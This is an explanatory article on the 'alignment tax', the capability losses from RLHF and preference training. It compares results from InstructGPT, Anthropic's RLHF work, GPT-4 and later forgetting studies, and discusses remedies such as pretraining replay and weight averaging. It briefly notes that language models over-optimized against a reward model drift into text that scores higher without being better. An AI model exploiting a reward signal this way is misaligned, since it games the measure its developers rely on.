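# The alignment tax of human-feedback training and its reversal

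## What is the alignment tax, and what would it mean for it to reverse?

The alignment tax is the loss of ability that can result when developers train a language model to behave as people want. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human judgments of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people much preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that this kind of training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They worried that such a loss gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but behave less well.

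Human-feedback training is part of post-training, which covers all the training after a model's long first run through a huge body of text. By 2026 post-training had a very different reputation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training and larger-scale reinforcement learning alone, arguing that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more cautious. It fitted trend lines to four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. On those three, "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, jumped ahead and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But heavier reinforcement learning was only one of several changes that arrived within the same few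 months.

So a kind of training that lowered GPT-3's test scores in 2022 is part of the phase that now gets credit for much of the progress in AI. Understanding how both can be true requires some knowledge of what each stage of training does.

### From base model to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular disposition to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, internet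 gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The output contains the right answer, but a test that expects only a name might still mark it wrong.

The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers, and its SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts. Lambert says this stage teaches format and provides the foundation for following instructions.

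Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of answers rather than on example answers to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so a set of nine answers yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers is the predicted log odds that a labeler would prefer the first to the second. A difference of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. In the last step, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them without a person needing to read them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers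 that score well.

The reward model only roughly approximates human judgment. It predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings were not in its training data about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the algorithm optimizes the reward hard enough, the language model can drift into text that scores higher but is no better. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It reduces the reward more the further the model's output probabilities move from those of a reference model. InstructGPT's reference was the SFT model rather than the base model, so the penalty offers little help with abilities that SFT has already weakened.

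RLHF with PPO takes a lot of memory because, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, it keeps four models loaded at once: the language model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a model that estimates future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. "Preference training" covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that learns from comparisons between answers.

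Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the main methods. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer in mathematics is correct or a program passes its tests. The algorithms resemble those of RLHF, but the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. This difference matters when judging how human feedback has harmed or helped models.

### Score before, score after

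The tax is a subtraction on a fixed set of tests:

tax = score before alignment training − score after it

A positive result means the score fell, and a negative result means it rose. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the average of five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on a full set of human preferences about harmlessness lowered its average from 76.86 to 71.44, a tax of 5.42 points. The same data lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average by only 1.49 points.

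The term also has an older and wider meaning in AI safety writing. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the whole extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, including developer time and computing. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Here the term means only the measured fall in capability.

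The formula's result depends on several choices, the most important of which is the baseline. Suppose a model scores 70 as a base model, 66 after SFT and 68 after RLHF. The final model has a tax of 2 points relative to the base model, which is the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. It has a gain of 2 points relative to the SFT model, which is the effect of RLHF alone.

Published studies use both baselines, sometimes with little attention to the difference. Ouyang and colleagues measured losses from GPT-3, the base model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, describe their method as similar but measure losses from the instruction-tuned model, which leaves out any loss caused by SFT. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write their formula with the pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start from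 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chat models that their developers had already post-trained. Kim and colleagues start from the same two models. These experiments measure the loss from a further round of alignment, which could be large even if the developers' own preference training had caused none.

The choice of test can also change the size of the measured tax, and even whether it shows up as a loss or a gain. After Sun and colleagues put the Llama model through SFT and then DPO on safety data, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.07 to 69.00. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, its score fell from 67.28 to 43.25. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 22.90 to 26.94, though both scores are close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options.

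The comparison also depends on the prompt. A zero-shot test gives the model only the task, while a few-shot test first shows it some solved examples. Base models usually gain more from the examples than post-trained models do, because the examples supply the format that post-training would otherwise have taught. In the human ratings of InstructGPT, labelers preferred its answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but to few-shot GPT-3's only 71% of the time. Testing the base model zero-shot therefore tends to overstate the benefit of post-training, since some of the apparent gain comes from the model learning what kind of answer to give.

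The alignment tax also depends on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) includes a test of a very light form of alignment, a prompt that casts the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. These results appeared under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so researchers had considered the possibility of a negative tax before InstructGPT appeared.

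### Two claims in one word

People who say the tax has reversed may mean that preference training no longer lowers capability scores, or that post-training as a whole raises them, and either claim can be true without the other.

Preference training and post-training as a whole can move a score in opposite directions. In the invented model above, RLHF raised the score from 66 to 68, so preference training did no harm, but post-training as a whole left the model 2 points below the base model. The reverse would happen if the base model scored 70 and the SFT model 66 as before, but RLHF lowered the score to 64 and a long run of RLVR on mathematics and code then raised it to 80. Post-training would have added 10 points even though preference training took away 2, and outsiders couldn't detect that loss if the developer published only the 70 and the 80.

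*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily the two claims can be confused. It argues that alignment has made almost all frontier models more capable, citing as evidence that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. But that comparison covers every stage of post-training, so it cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. Usefulness also differs from a capability score. Lambert's Llama model, for example, would be a poor assistant even though it gave the president's name.

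The evidence behind the puzzle is limited in the same way, because the 18 months of gains that SemiAnalysis describes and the acceleration that Epoch AI measured concern post-training or reasoning models in general, not human feedback specifically. Lambert writes that preference training brings a "smaller bump in capabilities" alongside its main effect on style, and treats RLVR as the stage that boosts performance where answers can be checked. If Lambert is right, both claims are true, but human feedback accounts for only a modest part of the gains.

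### Disappeared, moved or hidden

Higher scores after post-training do not show what happened to the loss that OpenAI saw in 2022. There are three competing explanations, and each can be right for different models or skills.

The tax may simply have disappeared. Cleaner preference data, better algorithms or larger models could have stopped preference training from doing the damage. If so, a model should score about the same just before and just after preference training. This should hold for the tests where GPT-3's scores fell, for newer tests, and for skills that nobody was trying to improve. Kim and colleagues measured a tax of 5.42 points in 2026, which is evidence that it has not disappeared everywhere. Their result is weaker evidence about the leading laboratories, because the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 and a public preference dataset from 2022.

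On another reading, the tax moved from headline averages to results that fewer people check. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a variant of DPO and compared it with its own SFT checkpoint on three tasks involving company filings. The DPO-trained model scored 0.55 points lower at extracting three facts from a passage, which was within the 5-point margin Yuan had set in advance for calling two scores equivalent. It scored 3.52 points lower at writing a structured request to a software tool and 30 points lower at sorting a query under one of five fixed labels. This pattern fits the training data, since most of the preference pairs favored long analytical answers and the sorting task requires only a label, but Yuan declines to infer a cause from three tasks on one model. If the sorting task had been one of fifty in a suite and the other scores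 had not changed, the 30-point drop would have lowered the average by 0.6 points. The tax could also move to properties that accuracy scores don't measure, such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) or the variety of its answers.

The remaining possibility is that a tax exists but does not show up in benchmarks. New benchmarks replace old ones, and if the new ones mainly test what post-training targets, they will not show losses elsewhere. Epoch AI's findings give some reason to take this seriously. The three measures on which progress accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and where laboratories have focused their reinforcement learning. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, which Epoch AI built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools.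 But progress on that measure was still steady, which is not a tax, and there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Measurement error can also show a tax where there is none. Partway through Yuan's training runs, accuracy at extracting facts appeared to fall to 61.6% under a scorer that required an exact match. Most of the answers marked wrong had "1" in place of "Item 1" or the reverse, and accuracy was 98.8% under a scorer that accepted either form. The model's answers had changed in format but hardly in correctness. Some of the early losses could have been of this sort, so it is necessary to check what the 2022 tests scored as well as what today's tests leave out.

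## What did the first experiments find?

The early evidence on the alignment tax comes mainly from five sets of experiments published between 2021 and 2024, and their results conflict. OpenAI found large losses in GPT-3, but Anthropic found that RLHF improved its largest models. OpenAI later found almost no change in GPT-4's exam results, while a mostly academic group found a clear loss in a small open model.

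### Losses in GPT-3

For the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared plain GPT-3 with three fine-tuned versions at each of three sizes, 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. "SFT" was trained only to imitate the labelers' demonstrations. "PPO" was trained with RLHF. "PPO-ptx", which OpenAI calls InstructGPT, was trained with RLHF with ordinary pretraining text mixed into the updates. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on four tests, with solved examples in the prompt.

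| Test (few-shot) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with reasoning (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and should reply "Not in background" when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. DROP also has questions about a passage, but the model has to count, compare or calculate to answer them. For example, one passage lists the share of a city's population in each age group, and the model has to work out which group was the second largest. Each HellaSwag item has the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations, only one of which makes sense. The translation test has 1,500 French sentences and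 is scored with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases the model's translation shares with a human one.

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, penalizing both extra and missing words. The expected answer to the DROP question is "25 to 44". On a simple word count, the correct reply "Residents aged 25 to 44 were second" would earn 60 points out of 100. A change in style can therefore lower F1 even if the model's reading comprehension is unchanged. The solved examples reduce this risk by showing the model how short an answer should be. HellaSwag avoids the problem because the model writes nothing, and OpenAI compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four endings.

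RLHF without the pretraining text lowered all four scores. The PPO model lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 7.5 on DROP and 3.2 percentage points on HellaSwag, and its translation score fell by a third. PPO-ptx recovered most of these losses. It matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but remained about 2 points behind on DROP and 3 behind on translation. Ouyang and colleagues list SQuADv2 among the tests on which PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3. This is true when the prompt contains no examples, but not for the few-shot scores above.

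Other scores rose after RLHF. RTE tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a short passage, and accuracy went from 61.4% for GPT-3 to 71.1% for PPO and 76.5% for PPO-ptx. The test has only 277 questions, so PPO answered just 27 more correctly than GPT-3. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for PPO and 68.9% for PPO-ptx. OpenAI had asked its labelers to take truthfulness into account, so the training was meant to improve it. The losses were concentrated in reading comprehension and translation, which made up little of what the labelers judged.

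The PPO models started from a separate model that had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The SFT models in the table had gone through them 16 times. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores, which is 14 points on SQuADv2, therefore doesn't isolate the damage done by reinforcement learning. The published results include no benchmark scores for the PPO models' starting point, so the table shows how much performance the whole procedure lost relative to GPT-3, but not how much of that loss came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

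The SFT column shows that imitation alone can lower performance. The SFT model scored lower than the PPO model on HellaSwag and lost almost 5 BLEU points on translation.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their results were "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". That describes PPO-ptx fairly well, though whether it matched GPT-3 depended partly on when training stopped. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, even with the pretraining text mixed in.

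### Larger models without a loss

Anthropic began looking for an alignment tax a few months before the InstructGPT paper appeared. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested a prompt made up of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made the small models worse at coding. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it could not have erased the ability, and the researchers supposed that it confused the models.

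On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy a little at every model size, including the largest. So did "context distillation", which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were always there. But changing the format of the questions, an arbitrary choice in the test's design, affected scores much more than the prompt did. The researchers also cautioned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

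The following year, Anthropic tested a stronger method, RLHF, on models in the same range of sizes (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations they asked for help and chose the better reply, while in the other they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the worse one. Anthropic trained its reward model on both sets. It used no human-written demonstrations and mixed in no pretraining text.

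The effect of the training depended on model size. The small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language fell, which Bai and colleagues called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did, which they called an "alignment bonus". The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which the large models did not improve. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

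The large RLHF models lost their lead over the base models when both were given examples in the prompt. The simplest explanation for the bonus is that RLHF made the models better at working out what a question requires, which examples can also do. If RLHF had taught them new facts or better reasoning, they should have kept some of their lead.

Bai and colleagues took models that Anthropic had already trained on Python code and gave them the same conversational RLHF, which included almost no programming. On HumanEval, where a model must complete a Python function from its description, the small models got worse and the large ones improved. The 52-billion-parameter model still outperformed its version without RLHF when allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem. But the gains were modest, and giving the version without RLHF a couple of code examples in its prompt worked slightly better. When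 the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF brought no improvement.

The experiment's design may explain some of the contrast between small and large models. Nearly all the human comparisons were of replies written by 52-billion-parameter models, so a reward model trained on them had little training text like a small model's output. Bai and colleagues also found the smaller models harder to train stably. For multiple-choice questions, they listed the answer options in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF need not lower a large model's scores. It is weaker evidence that RLHF must lower a small model's scores, because a reward model trained on small models' own replies might have led to better results.

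OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison for a much more capable model. OpenAI tested the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the LSAT to sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The quantitative section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the writing portion of the SAT fell from 90.9% to 84.1%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Most of these changes are weak evidence because the exams are short. The GRE section has 40 questions and the SAT portion 44, so the changes amount to four more correct answers on the first and three fewer on the second. The longest exam, a medical self-assessment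 with 1,080 questions, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, while the three sommelier tests, each with around 300 to 400 questions, rose by 2 to 3 points. Counting every question equally, rather than every exam, turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2, so the overall change is close to zero either way.

This is a fairer comparison than many, because OpenAI put example questions with worked explanations in the prompt, which gave the base model a format to follow. But it covers only the exams' multiple-choice questions and not the written answers, because OpenAI thought its method for those probably favored a model that could follow instructions. OpenAI also disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell whether RLHF was harmless on its own or whether OpenAI protected the model's abilities with something like PPO-ptx.

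The report also did not repeat the tests that had revealed the tax in GPT-3. It gives GPT-4's scores on DROP and HellaSwag, but only for the base model. The exam results show that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions, but they do not show how it affected reading comprehension or translation.

### Why the results differ

Lin and colleagues combined parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments, which helps to separate the possible explanations. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, then aligned it with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For their main experiments they used a simpler method than PPO. In each round the model wrote 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best reply to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA on the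 chosen replies. They tested it on much the same tasks as OpenAI had, including SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation.

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose at first and fell later. Lin and colleagues show the size of the tax in graphs rather than a table of before-and-after scores. In their main comparison, reading scores lie between about 11 and 18 F1 points and commonsense accuracy between about 54% and 55%, which suggests a loss of several points in reading and around one in common sense. The reading scores were low to begin with, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a model that reads well would fare.

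The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. InstructGPT's score drops include any harm from training on demonstrations, a step Anthropic skipped. Lin and colleagues found a tax even when they compared against their instruction-tuned model, so training on preferences can lower scores by itself, which InstructGPT's table cannot show.

Bai and colleagues emphasized model size as the explanation. They warned that research on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The loss in a 3-billion-parameter model fits their pattern, but InstructGPT's results do not. The next table shows how far each PPO model fell below the GPT-3 model of the same size, again with examples in the prompt.

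| Loss from GPT-3 to PPO | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 10.75 | 9.99 | 17.80 |
| DROP (F1) | 3.82 | 2.97 | 7.49 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 9.72 | 5.53 | 13.35 |

The largest model lost the most on every test. Its higher starting scores only partly explain this, because it also lost the largest share of its score. On SQuADv2, the 175-billion-parameter model lost 26% of GPT-3's score and the smallest model lost 18%. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model avoided such losses.

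One possible reason for the heavy losses at 175 billion parameters is the size of the reward model. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of GPT-3, so its largest model was trained against one about 29 times smaller than itself. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, and that assistants trained against small ones eventually scored badly when rated by a 52-billion-parameter reward model. But neither company tested whether the size of the reward model affects benchmark scores, and Ouyang and colleagues reported that in early trials a 6-billion-parameter reward model produced equally strong assistants.

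The pretraining text doesn't explain the difference either. OpenAI needed it to bring its model back to roughly GPT-3's level, while Anthropic's large models kept their scores without it. Anthropic also used a much weaker KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001, against OpenAI's 0.02), and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. If safeguards against drift explained the difference, the scores of Anthropic's models should have fallen more than those of OpenAI's.

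The choice of tests explains more. Of the four tests in the InstructGPT table, Anthropic's suite left out SQuAD, DROP and translation and included only HellaSwag, on which the PPO model lost least. Both Anthropic's suite and the GPT-4 comparison relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. The experiment on OpenLLaMA-3B gives the best evidence that this matters, because the model, the data and the training method were the same for every test. Early in training, the model got better at commonsense questions and worse at reading and translation, so a researcher who ran only the commonsense tests and stopped early would have reported a bonus.

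The bonus Anthropic found and the tax OpenAI found are mostly compatible. RLHF could have damaged a large model's reading comprehension and translation while leaving its multiple-choice scores intact, and none of the experiments on large models rules this out. The results conflict directly on HellaSwag, where GPT-3 lost about 3 percentage points and Anthropic's two largest models gained. The two companies used different models, preference data and reward models, and the published results aren't enough to determine which of these differences was responsible.

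By the time of the OpenLLaMA experiments, researchers were also using "alignment tax" to mean forgetting. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Stephen Casper and others, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for this usage, and add that nobody had yet studied such forgetting comprehensively across RLHF methods. Using the term this way assumes that forgetting caused the lower score, but a wordier style of answer can also lower F1.

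## Why did the training lower scores, and what removes the loss?

Alignment training could lower a test score by overwriting weights that a skill depends on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It could also leave the skill intact but change how the model interprets prompts, so that it replies to a French sentence instead of translating it. The reward may also take no account of the skill, so that nothing in the training keeps the score from falling. This would explain why the training allowed a loss, but the loss could still take either form.

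The remedy depends on whether the model still has the skill. If it does, a better prompt can recover it, but otherwise the model needs to learn it again.

### Is the skill gone or only hidden?

Researchers can test whether a skill is hidden rather than erased by trying to bring it back without teaching it again. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that such skills are hidden in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Chen, Razin and colleagues summarize the argument in *Retaining by Doing* (2025): a language model is a mixture of behaviors suited to different tasks, it forgets when it infers the wrong task from the prompt, and a carefully chosen prompt can undo the forgetting.

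*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that had correctly labeled the logical relation between two sentences as "entailment". After learning other tasks, it answered the same question with "Health and Wellness", a topic label from one of those tasks. The researchers took 100 such forgotten items from each task and recovered about 90% of them by adding a string of irrelevant text to the prompts. They had searched for strings that made a target output more likely, so an ordinary prompt might recover less.

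Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, and then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining could not have supplied the missing facts, because the two halves did not overlap. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same procedure recovered about 96%.

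Some forgetting is real, though. In a similar experiment, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that recall of old facts could collapse, partly recover while the model trained only on new facts, and then decline slowly and permanently. The paper's explanation is that the model's internal representations of different facts share a component. A training step on a new fact therefore shifts all the old representations towards the new answers, but hardly changes their positions relative to one another. Transformers also rescale each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts build up, and these do not reverse.

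When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from a small transformer's representations, the collapse disappeared. But the collapse occurred only when the new answers were concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. When the new answers overlapped with all the old ones, the model forgot slowly and steadily from the start.

These experiments taught models new facts or tasks and did not use RLHF. For the loss in GPT-3, the closest thing to a recovery test is comparing scores with and without solved examples in the prompt, since examples make the task clear.

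The 175-billion-parameter PPO model trailed GPT-3 on all three tasks, and putting examples in the prompt narrowed the gap from 14.5 points to 7.5 on DROP, but only from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuADv2 and from 14.8 to 13.4 on translation. Misread prompts can therefore explain about half of the loss on DROP but only a small part of the other two losses, unless a few examples are not enough to correct the misreading.

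There is also good evidence that the reward depended little on these skills. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison data, only 2.6% of prompts were questions about a supplied text, while 45.6% were requests to generate something, such as a story. More than 96% of the data was in English, so a model could get much worse at French with hardly any effect on its reward.

The reward may even have favored habits that lowered scores. OpenAI told its labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Hedging would lower an F1 score even when the model could answer correctly.

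### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, adds the missing skills to the training objective. The model is trained to maximize:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's own answer, z is a passage of pretraining text, and E means an average. π_RL is the probability the model in training assigns to a text, and π_SFT is the probability the frozen fine-tuned model assigns to it.

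The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the answer. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the answer becomes more probable than it was under the fine-tuned model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty mild. If an answer has become a million times more probable, the logarithm is 13.8 and the penalty is 0.28. That only cancels the reward advantage of an answer that labelers would prefer 57% of the time.

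The last term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well. OpenAI set its weight, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every RLHF episode (one prompt and one answer), or about two million examples in all. This doubled the training time. With four examples per episode, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. With 32, early results suggested better human ratings, but training took several times as long. The whole PPO-ptx run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining needed.

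To choose γ, Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more removed the losses on DROP and SQuADv2. Higher values also lowered the reward but barely changed human ratings. A value of 27.8 worked at all three model sizes.

OpenAI also tested a stronger KL penalty without pretraining text. Even with β at 2.0, 100 times the default, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did not fully recover on DROP or SQuADv2, and its reward fell sharply. Damage from SFT to the reference model cannot explain the incomplete recovery, because OpenAI measured the penalty in these runs against GPT-3 itself.

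A more likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, few of which involve translation or short answers about a passage. The model can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts while changes to the same weights alter its behavior on other tasks. Pretraining text is far more varied, and GPT-3 learned to read and translate from it.

The largest PPO-ptx model's 2-point deficit on DROP grew to 12.3 points when the prompt contained no examples, so examples could undo most of the remaining loss. On SQuADv2, by contrast, the gap without examples shrank from 20.6 points to 4.5.

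### Averaging the weights

Replaying pretraining text requires having it, and many developers who fine-tune open models do not. Lin and colleagues looked for methods that avoid this requirement and found that one of the simplest worked best. Model averaging takes the weights before and after RLHF and blends them:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

If a weight was 0.10 before RLHF and 0.30 after it, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.20. An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the RLHF model, so developers can try several blends without further training.

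Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and penalties on changes to the model's outputs. Every method that reduced the tax also reduced the reward, but for a given reward, averaging preserved more of the tested skills than nearly all the other methods. It also beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. But that text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, and OpenAI had found four pretraining examples per episode too few, so replaying more text might have worked better.

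Lin and colleagues argue that averaging works because two models trained differently rely on partly different features of the input. When the tasks share features, the averaged model can use both sets, which makes it more reliable than either original model. This should apply most to a transformer's lower layers, which represent basic properties of words that both conversation and translation need. Averaging only those layers did improve both the reward and the test scores. Other layers showed different trade-offs, so Lin and colleagues divided the network into parts and chose an α for each to maximize reward for a given overall tax. This worked better than a single α in OpenLLaMA-3B, and they extended the result to Mistral-7B.

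In Sun and colleagues' experiments, safety training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for following instructions by 24 points, and averaging recovered 19 of them. But averaging also undid more than a third of the safety gain. Safety training had raised the model's score on StrongReject, which tests resistance to harmful requests, from 56.59 to 99.87, and averaging lowered it to 83.29.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

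The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. SFT usually trains on answers from other sources, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has just produced. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. As the models improved at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly the same scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with SFT got worse.

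Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task move from the original, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 40%, B 20% and C 40%, and that A and B are both correct. Rewarding correct answers removes C and scales up the others, to 67% for A and 33% for B. If the SFT examples all happen to use B, fitting them means raising B to 100%. Both trained models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.51 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

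They tested this idea on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognizing clothing. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, which counts against the simple view that more overwriting means more forgetting. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

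In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers used SFT to train the small network on the correct labels that required the least change from the original. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the solution it reaches, which other methods can reach too.

Chen and colleagues independently found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table compares SFT on a larger model's answers with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task in percentage points, and "drop" is the average loss on other tasks.

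| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
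| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

But they disagree about the cause. Chen and colleagues credit training on fresh answers from the model itself, and report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

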